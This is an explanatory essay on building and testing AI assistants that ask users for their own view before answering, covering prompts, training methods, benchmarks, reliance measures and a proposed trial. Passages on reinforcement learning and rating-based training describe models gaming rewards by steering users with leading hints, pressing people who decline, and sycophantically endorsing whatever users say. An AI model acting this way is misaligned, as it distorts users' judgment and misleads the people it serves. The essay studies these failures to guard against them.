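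### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that describes how it wants Claude to think and behave. In it, the company asks Claude to protect users' ability to reason for themselves, including by "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude". But Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone wants a piece of code without learning to write it. It also compares appropriate trust in an AI to trust in a good doctor or an encyclopedia, whose claims people often can't check, and wants that trust to depend on how reliable the source is.

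In the same document, Anthropic wants Claude to give frank advice suited to the person's situation, without defensive caution. In the pension case, concern for independent thinking is a reason to ask the woman which way she leans, but frankness is a reason to tell her what to do. The test of endorsement on reflection doesn't settle which is better, because nobody knows whether people like her would later be glad to have been asked.

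OpenAI's December 2025 Model Spec tells models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the user's time before asking a clarifying question. If a conversation seems to conflict with the user's long-term goals, the model should mention this briefly and then respect the user's decision. OpenAI also wants models to discourage emotional dependence and isolation, which is a different concern from users letting a model think for them. The Spec also says that the facts in an answer should not change with how the user phrases the question, and content steering would violate this standard.

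In these documents, neither company asks its models to get the user's judgment before answering, but both leave room for it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a math tutor that must not give away answers. When a student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, OpenAI wants it to keep tutoring. A school can therefore already impose a design that is stricter than the one considered here and that students can't switch off.

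### Putting the request in a system prompt

The easiest way to make a model ask first is a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it needs no reward signal. Everett and colleagues built their diagnostic partner entirely this way, with no additional training.

Lopez and colleagues reproduce the prompt. After the clinician describes the case, the model must "pause and ask" whether they would like to paste in their own assessment, then wait for a reply before it begins its analysis. The prompt ends by repeating this rule: "Never analyze until that choice is explicitly made." If the clinician declines, the model analyzes the case, discusses it, and invites them to share their reasoning at the end. If they accept, the model gives its own analysis and then a synthesis that labels each item by its origin.

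This prompt handles refusal well, since a clinician who says no gets a full analysis at once and a later chance to compare views. But it includes only a question about whether they want to share an assessment, not an instruction to form one. In the trial, the researchers had already required the clinician-first group to write out their diagnoses. An ordinary user could say no to the same question without having thought about the case at all.

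The prompt also tells the model to critique any item that only the clinician proposed, but not items that only the model proposed. A clinician reading the synthesis may conclude that their own ideas are the doubtful ones. A better prompt would ask the model to scrutinize both equally.

Even in a supervised trial, six physicians, or 14% of the clinician-first group, did not follow the procedure on every case, although some had only failed to open a new chat. People using a chatbot at home, without a researcher's instructions, would surely depart from it more often.

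A hospital can put "always pause" in a prompt because every conversation there concerns a patient. A general assistant's prompt would have to contain the whole rule for when to ask, and the model would have to apply it in every conversation, including long ones where the instructions are far from the latest message.

### Fine-tuning on example conversations

Developers can instead train the behavior into the model. In supervised fine-tuning, people or another model write conversations in which the assistant behaves as intended. The developer then adjusts the model's weights to make each word of the assistant's replies more probable, given the text before it. This trains the model to imitate the examples, without measuring whether the question helped anyone.

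If most training examples that mention money or illness include a request for the user's view, the model may learn to ask whenever a prompt mentions them, even when a child has swallowed a battery. Contrasting examples can reduce the problem. In one, a parent writes that a child swallowed a battery a minute ago, and the model tells them to go to the hospital. In another, a parent asks whether a child with mild hearing loss should have an operation next spring. This parent has time to think and probably has some basis for a view, so the model asks for it before answering.

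It is hard to keep a model from asking too often when few conversations call for the user's judgment. Suppose one conversation in 100 does, and the model asks in 90% of those but also, by mistake, in 5% of the others. In every 100 conversations it will ask about six times, about five of them unnecessarily. Users would soon learn that the question usually has no purpose. For even half of its requests to be worthwhile, the model would have to ask by mistake in fewer than 1% of the other conversations.

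The training examples also have to match the model's uncertainty, which a person writing them can't see. A developer could ask the model each training question 20 times and include a request for the user's view only where its answers conflict. This would miss questions the model gets wrong every time, which are the ones where users most need to think for themselves.

In the training examples, the turns after the assistant asks for the user's view matter as much as the request itself. If the users are nearly always right, the model may learn to ask for a view and then endorse it. The examples need some users who are confidently wrong, with an assistant that disagrees and explains why. They also need users who reply "just tell me" and get a full answer in the next message, without a second request or a comment about the value of thinking for oneself.

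### Rewarding what happens later in the conversation

In reinforcement learning, the model tries various replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so nobody has to write the ideal reply. Developers often score one reply at a time, which puts questions at a disadvantage. If a user asks for advice about a pension, "Which way are you leaning?" contains no information about pensions, so it looks worse than a confident recommendation, even if asking it would have led to a better outcome by the end of the conversation.

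Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem for clarifying questions in *CollabLLM*. For each candidate reply, a second model plays the user and continues the conversation several times. The score depends on how those conversations turn out:

value of a reply = average over simulated continuations of (task success − length penalty + interactivity score)

A question can now earn a high score if it leads to a better document or program. In a test with 201 people, the trained model raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. The simulated users in training had a definite goal that the assistant needed to discover, so asking about it helped. When an assistant asks for the user's own judgment first, it may already have everything it needs, and the benefit has to come from a change in how the user thinks.

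The reward would therefore have to depend on the user's decision instead of the quality of the assistant's answer:

reward = 1 if the user's final decision is right, 0 if it is wrong, minus a cost for the user's time

Using the meal figures and not yet counting time, this reward leads to the same rule for when to ask. A model that can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong would learn to ask for the user's judgment first on those and answer the rest directly.

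But this works only if the simulated users make the same mistakes as real ones. If they never clung to a wrong first answer, asking would seem to gain 1 point even when the model is right 95% of the time. The model would then learn to ask almost everywhere, unless the extra time outweighed that gain. Language models playing users may well be too quick to accept good arguments. Developers would need to fit the simulation to experiments with people, and those experiments have so far given conflicting results about how stubborn people are.

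A model can also earn this reward by steering the user's judgment. It could ask, "Which way are you leaning, given that the monthly payments overtake the lump sum after fifteen years?" The hint pushes the woman toward the model's answer, and whenever that answer is right, training will reinforce the hint. One safeguard is to have a separate model read only the assistant's question and guess which option the assistant favors. If it guesses better than chance, the developer reduces the reward.

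A simpler reward, such as points for obtaining the user's view, would teach the model other shortcuts. It would learn to ask whether or not it helps, and to press people who decline ("Just a quick gut feeling before I answer?"). After a refusal, the safest rule is to score any second request as a failure, however well the conversation ends.

Developers also can't reward the right answer unless they know what it is. They know the diagnosis in a solved case, but they can't score the pension decision until the woman dies. They would have to train the model on questions with known answers and hope that the habit of asking first carries over to choices that depend on people's values, where asking for a judgment may work quite differently.

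### Why users' ratings push the other way

Developers also train models on people's preferences. Users or paid raters pick the better of two replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to produce replies that score well. If people prefer being agreed with, this process will favor agreement.

In an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Hall and Hart (2026) tested which kind of chatbot people like. Lee (2026) reports in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* that 438 participants each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model behaving as it normally does.

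People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The ordinary model had similar effects to the validating one. A company that trained for user enjoyment would therefore have chosen the validating chatbot, even though it prompted less thought.

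The experiment compared ways of responding, so it can't show how people would rate an assistant that asks for their view and then answers. People's feeling that they learned something is also weaker evidence than a test, and they may write at length simply because they are defending themselves. The experiment also can't show why the ordinary model resembled the validating one. Lee attributes the resemblance to training on answers that people like, citing 2023 research by Anthropic and OpenAI's account of what went wrong with GPT-4o in 2025.

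Users don't rate assistants lower for every kind of question. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people discussed a health question of their own with two assistants and preferred the one that asked about their circumstances. But that assistant asked for facts rather than for their judgment, and one of its layouts showed the current answer in a column beside the questions. People may accept questions when they can see the answer improve as they reply. An assistant that asks for the user's judgment first can't show them this, because it has to withhold its answer until they reply.

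Rating-based training could also teach an ask-first model to approve of whatever the user replies, which would be easy to miss because the model would still ask its question. Once the woman has said that she prefers the lump sum, the assistant can please her by agreeing. If it recommends the monthly payments instead, it has first made her work and then told her she is wrong, and she may rate it lower for both. Learning to agree with her would be worse than answering at once, because the assistant would be repeating her own opinion as if it were an independent one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports experiments in which people trusted and preferred affirming models even though these models distorted their judgment.

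A rating given at the end of a chat also misses later harms. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that effect across five studies with 3,075 participants. A user who presses thumbs up can't report that conversations with friends will later feel like harder work.

Developers could keep ratings of the opening question out of training and reward accuracy separately from approval. They can also counteract some of the damage after training. Lee describes a Georgia Tech simulation in which a single instruction not to merely agree cut replies that affirmed delusions by 73.8%. Such an instruction is easy to add, but a company competing for users may not want to keep it if people like the product less.

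### Always on, triggered, offered or chosen

A developer who has trained the behavior still has to decide when users meet it.

| Design | Who gets the question | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | Everyone, before every answer | Doesn't depend on the model's judgment | Delays urgent and trivial answers |
| Triggered | Users whose question is serious, can wait and leaves the model in doubt | Asks where it is likely to help | The model may misjudge the stakes or its own accuracy |
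| Skippable offer | Users who accept an invitation to answer first | Nobody has to take part | People who would benefit may decline |
| User setting | People who have turned it on | Users have consented in advance | Few may find it or keep it on |

Always asking first is indefensible in a general assistant, because it would delay an answer to the parent of the child with the battery. It can be sensible in a narrow product. According to Sendfull's summary in *Cognitive Offloading to AI*, a March 2026 report found that prompts to reflect worked when people could not skip them. This account is secondhand, but it fits the concern that people will skip the question when they most need it. A medical school could reasonably require trainees to give their own judgment first, but a company that required this of the general public would deny some adults a direct answer.

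Triggering and skipping work well together. For the pension, the assistant could collect the woman's facts and aims, work out that the options are close, and write: "I have a recommendation ready. Would you like to tell me which way you're leaning first, or see it now?" If the model has written its answer before reading her view, her view can't influence that answer, and if she chooses to see it now, she loses only a few seconds. She also knows that an answer exists, so she has less reason to take the question for a refusal.

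A triggered offer would still be hard to justify as a default today, because no experiment has shown that a model can pick the right moments or that ordinary users decide better when it does. A user setting needs less proof and isn't paternalistic, because users choose it themselves. Someone can turn it on in a calm moment to restrain themselves later, much as people ask a bank to block gambling payments.

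The setting's weakness is that people seldom look for a remedy to a habit they haven't noticed. The analysis that Cheng and colleagues showed their participants suggests a way around this. An assistant could occasionally show users how many personal decisions they had brought to it that month, and offer the setting at the same time. Some would be content with the number, but others might choose to have the assistant ask what they think first, and a developer could most fairly begin with them.

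## How to test a model that asks first

Before offering an ask-first setting, a developer needs to know whether the model asks at the right moments, whether its own answer stays independent of the user's, and whether people decide better as a result. Each needs its own test because a model can pass one and fail another. It might ask only about close, serious decisions and then endorse whatever the user says, or it might give an independent answer that users ignore. A developer can check timing and independence on every new version of the model without recruiting users, but only an experiment with people can show whether their decisions improve.

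### Does the model ask at the right moments?

To test timing, the developer needs a set of conversations labelled "ask" or "answer at once". A question about a swallowed battery gets "answer at once", and one about a close pension decision gets "ask". Some conversations should be nearly alike but have different labels, so that the model can't pass by reacting to words such as "pension" or "child". In others, the user should already have stated a view, or should bring up the decision only after thirty messages about something else.

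The results give two error rates:

missed questions = "ask" conversations where the model answers at once ÷ all "ask" conversations

needless questions = "answer at once" conversations where the model asks ÷ all "answer at once" conversations

Developers should report how often a model asks when it should separately from how often it asks needlessly, because averaging the two would be misleading. So few real conversations call for the user's judgment that needless questions would outnumber useful ones unless their rate stayed below about 1%. A model that asks needlessly 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of getting through 300 conversations without doing so, so developers need a perfect score on roughly 300 or more to show that the rate is lower. They should also report urgent cases separately, since one delay there could matter more than dozens of needless questions about films.

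People can label a question's urgency and stakes once, but whether the model should doubt its answer depends on the model. For questions with known answers, the developer can run the model 20 times on each question and label it "ask" if fewer than 16 of the answers are right. These labels will change as the model improves. The repeated runs will also reveal questions that the model always gets wrong.

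The test should continue after the model asks. A scripted user replies "just tell me", and the model passes only if its next message gives a full answer and doesn't ask again. The developer should compare that answer with the one the model gives when it doesn't ask first, to check whether users who decline to give their judgment get a worse answer.

### What existing benchmarks cover

The closest existing benchmark is *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well assistants support people's ability to shape their own lives. GPT-4.1 wrote 500 user messages for each of six behaviors. Another model, o3, graded each reply by starting at ten points and deducting for specified faults. The table gives scores as percentages for 25 models released up to August 2025.

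| Behavior | What earns a high score | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for a crucial missing fact | 24.2 | 81.4 (GPT-5 Thinking) |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an unusual personal value | 42.1 | 66.9 (Llama 4 Scout) |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim | 39.6 | 85.3 (GPT-5 Thinking) |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life choice to the user | 39.2 | 80.5 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
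| Encourage learning | Guiding a learner without giving the answer | 33.5 | 62.0 (Claude 4.1 Opus) |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to act as a friend or therapist | 33.0 | 93.5 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |

Sturgeon and colleagues later tested nine models from 2026 on a smaller set of 600 messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 72.9% across all six behaviors and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 71.3%, compared with 44.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 39.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Newer models have since replaced these as well.

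Asking for the user's own judgment is not one of the six behaviors. Every message in the clarifying-question test leaves out something crucial, so a model that asked about everything could score well. The test of important decisions ends after one reply, so an assistant that postpones its recommendation looks the same as one that refuses to give any. That test also rewards leaving the decision to the user, but the woman with the pension wants a recommendation.

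The system prompt can change the benchmark results considerably. Models scored 30.1 points higher on average on deferring important decisions when the prompt told them to support the user's autonomy than when it told them to answer directly. Developers should therefore test a model with the system prompts it will be used with.

People also disagree about what good support looks like. When 468 people graded some of the replies, an individual's grades agreed only weakly with the average of the others' (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). Grades from o3 agreed better with the human average, at 0.58. Labeling conversations "ask" or "answer at once" would therefore require several labelers for each conversation, with disputed cases reported separately.

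### Does the model's answer stay independent?

The developer can measure steering by giving the model three versions of the same question, one with no user view, one with a correct view and one with a wrong view, while keeping all the facts the same. The model answers each version many times because its answers vary from run to run. Lopez and colleagues used this paired design for their diagnostic cases and found that a misleading view did serious damage to some models' performance and almost none to others'.

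pull of a view = share of runs that give the user's answer after seeing it − share that give the same answer without seeing it

Comparing how far users' right and wrong views shift the model's answers helps show whether it is weighing those views or copying them. If both shift its answers by 20 points, it is probably copying. If right views shift them by 20 points and wrong views by only 2, the model can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

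The method also works when there is no right answer. For the pension, the developer would keep the woman's age, mortgage and family history fixed and change only the preference she states. Suppose the model recommends the lump sum in 6 of 20 runs when she states no preference, 14 when she leans towards it, and 3 when she leans towards the monthly payments. The model would then recommend the lump sum 55 percentage points more often when she leans towards it than when she leans towards the monthly payments.

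Twenty runs of each version of one question can reliably detect only shifts of about 40 points or more, so the test needs many questions. Running the same question more times can't replace them, because how easily a model is steered may vary by topic. Lopez and colleagues analysed their 61 cases with a statistical model that allowed for differences between cases.

A model that ignored everything the user wrote would pass this test, so the developer should add a version in which the user mentions a new fact that ought to change the answer. The developer should also check for omissions. If the woman writes only about dying early, the model's answers should mention the possibility of living to 95 as often as they do when she states no view.

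If the software saves the model's answer before the user replies, the user's view can't influence that answer. The paired test should then cover the revised recommendation and any synthesis, because the model writes those after reading the user's view.

### Does the person rely on it appropriately?

Suppose people make 1,000 decisions, each between two options. As in the earlier example, they are right 60% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. They answer first, see the AI's answer and then make a final decision.

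| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 480 | 480 |
| Wrong | Right | 320 | 208 |
| Right | Wrong | 120 | 72 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 80 | 0 |

People end up right in 760 of the 1,000 decisions, or 76%. The AI is wrong in 200 decisions, and people give its wrong answer in 128 of those (48 + 80), so the overreliance rate is 64%. They reject its advice in 112 of the 800 decisions where it is right, so the underreliance rate is 14%.

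The overreliance rate includes 80 decisions in which people were already wrong before they saw any advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, explain that Schemmer and colleagues addressed this problem in 2023 with two measures that count only cases where the advice could have changed a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

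relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

In the example, these are 208 ÷ 320 = 0.65 and 72 ÷ 120 = 0.60. Ideally both would be 1. People who always followed the AI would score 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, so researchers need to report both.

An overall reliance score can rise even when people get no better at overriding wrong advice. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment (2026), adding explanations to the AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%).

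Both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures require people to answer first, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide before seeing the advice. The standard way to measure reliance is therefore an ask-first design, which may change the behavior that researchers want to measure. This is also why so many experiments on AI advice can't show whether order matters.

### Comparing people who never gave a first answer

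Weight of advice, (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial), has the same limitation. Suppose an answer-first assistant estimates that the woman will live to 85, and she settles on 80. If she would have said 75 on her own, the weight is 0.5, but if she would have said 60, it is 0.8. Asking her afterwards what she would have said doesn't solve the problem, because the 85 may already have influenced her.

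One solution is to vary the advice at random. Some people in each group see an estimate of 80 and others see 90, and researchers compare their final answers:

average influence = (average final answer after 90 − average final answer after 80) ÷ (90 − 80)

If these averages are 85 and 78 in the answer-first group, the influence is 0.7. If they are 81 and 77 in the ask-first group, it is 0.4. Random assignment makes people's own views similar on average whichever estimate they see, so the influence can be measured without knowing anyone's first answer.

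For choices between options, researchers can compare how often each group is right when the AI is right and when it is wrong. For written work, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) compared every text with the same AI suggestion, whether or not the writer had seen it. The texts of people who had not seen it show how much similarity arises by chance. In the experiment, which had 47 participants, those who saw a complete AI answer wrote texts closer to it in wording and sentiment.

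Copying a good answer can be sensible, so similarity isn't always a sign of overreliance. Researchers can test whether people accept bad material in a conversation by planting errors and seeing which ones people keep. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, with 77 people who solved quizzes, summarized an article and planned a trip. People who kept more of the errors tended to skip the instructions and paste in whole sections. Some hesitated and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but accepted the error anyway. Recording what people do can therefore help explain a result, but a follow-up question doesn't show that someone caught the error.

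### How well could they have done?

A decision-theoretic benchmark compares people's results with the best results they could have achieved with the information they had. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the better of two baseline results, always following the AI or always following the person. In the 1,000 decisions, always following the AI would score 80%.

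To do better, people need some sign of when to trust themselves. Suppose they feel confident in 110 of the 440 disagreements and are right in 77 of those, but are right in only 43 of the remaining 330. An ideal decision-maker would side with the person in those 110 cases and with the AI in the other 330. That would give 480 + 77 + 287 = 844 right decisions, or 84.4%, compared with the 76% that people achieved.

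Guo and colleagues divide this gap into two parts. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 75% of disagreements, but the people in the example followed it in only 58%. Someone who followed it in 58% but picked the best cases would be right 78.9% of the time. Following the AI too seldom therefore lowers accuracy by 5.5 percentage points (reliance loss), and following it in the wrong cases lowers it by another 2.9 (discrimination loss). An assistant could reduce the reliance loss by telling people how accurate it is, but to reduce the discrimination loss, it has to help them recognize which of its answers are wrong.

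This distinction can change what researchers conclude. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people followed the AI too often. They found that following it too often reduced performance only slightly, and that most of the loss came from following it in the wrong cases. In another experiment, the AI was so much better than the participants that even ideal use of their judgments would hardly have improved on the AI alone, so asking for those judgments first could not have helped much.

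Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a trial by Fogliato and colleagues that varied order directly. Participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again, either before seeing an AI's prediction or with it already on the screen. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues think this conclusion needs re-examining, because the baseline and the best achievable result differed between the two groups.

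*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that someone who perfectly combined their own judgment with an AI's would never do worse than they would alone, but would gain less the more the AI's information overlapped with their own. This is another reason to test independence, because an assistant that repeats the user's view increases the overlap.

### Ratings and simulated users

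Asking people whether the assistant helped is a poor substitute for measuring what they do, though it costs much less. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more did follow its advice more often, but self-reported reliance explained only 18% of the variation. Satisfaction is even less informative about accuracy, since someone can be delighted with an assistant that agreed with their mistake. A trial should still record annoyance, because annoyed users may stop using the assistant.

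Simulated users are cheap and can run thousands of test conversations overnight. They are useful for finding out whether a model asks twice, ignores a refusal or changes its answer under pressure, but much less useful for predicting how real people will respond to being asked.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated users, who were more cooperative and volunteered more information. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of those from GPT-4o, one of the simulators. A simulated user might therefore answer "Which way are you leaning?" with a considered paragraph where a real user would type "not sure".

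In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of simulator also changed an assistant's success rate by up to 9 percentage points, three times the difference that a trial of asking first might be designed to detect. Simulated users were also worse stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American English. In a medical study, Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, who scored better than the real people and whose scores only weakly predicted the real results.

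Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing systems broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. For an ask-first model, a developer could use simulation to narrow twenty wordings of the question down to two or three, then test those with people.

### A trial that could settle the question

No trial so far has separated the effects of committing to a view, waiting for the answer, and reading a synthesis. A trial that randomly assigned people to six groups could separate them.

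| Group | What participants see |
|---|---|
| No AI | The case only |
| At once | The assistant's answer immediately |
| Wait | The same answer after a delay |
| Ask first | A request for their view, which they can skip, then the answer |
| At once with synthesis | The answer, then a request for their view, then a synthesis of the two |
| Ask first with synthesis | A request for their view, then the answer, then a synthesis |

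Comparing "ask first" with "at once" gives the full effect of the design. Comparing it with "wait" shows how much of that effect comes from forming a view rather than from the delay, provided the waits are as long as the ask-first group takes to reply. Both synthesis groups state a view and read a comparison, so they differ only in order.

Each participant would decide ten written cases over two weeks, so that the assistant's question had time to become routine. The cases would involve serious choices that can wait and have known best answers, such as a pension decision for someone whose health, debts and aims are described. Participants would earn a bonus for each correct decision. Everyone with an assistant would see the same saved answer to a case, appearing at the same speed, so their own views could not affect it.

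One of the ten answers would be wrong, which is far more realistic than the 30% in the first mammogram experiment or the 50% in the trial with trainee teachers. The researchers should run the model repeatedly on these cases and use its real mistakes, since invented ones may be easier to spot. Half of the wrong answers should fail to account for a fact in the case, to test whether people who have written down their reasons notice omissions more often. The researchers would tell participants at the start that the assistant can be wrong, and give them the correct answers at the end.

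The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. The trial with 70 physicians was looking for 10 points and found 3. For an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, such as 82% against 85%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.82 × 0.18 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,400 decisions

This assumes that every decision is independent, but one person's ten decisions will resemble one another. If the correlation between them is 0.1, each group needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many decisions, or about 4,560 decisions from 456 people.

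Detecting a rise in dropout from 2% to 5% takes slightly more people, about 585 in each group. With 600 in each group, or 3,600 in all, the trial could also detect a 2.6-point difference in accuracy, the loss expected from the meal figures for an assistant that is right 90% of the time. The trial should count everyone who closes the assistant before its answer appears as a dropout, but still let them decide the case alone, as they might at home. Their decisions should stay in their group's results, as should those of people who skip the question, because removing either would make asking first look better than it is.

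Each group with an assistant would then make 600 decisions after wrong advice, enough to detect a difference of about 7 percentage points if roughly 30% of people catch the error. For omissions alone, the smallest detectable difference would be about 10 percentage points.

Four weeks after the last case, participants would decide ten new ones without the assistant. Comparing the groups with the people who never had AI would show whether using the assistant had improved or weakened their judgment, and whether asking first made a difference. If 70% returned and got about 60% of the cases right, the test could detect a gap of about 4 percentage points. The researchers should also compare the groups' return rates, because if people who disliked being questioned stay away, the ask-first group's score will look better than it should.
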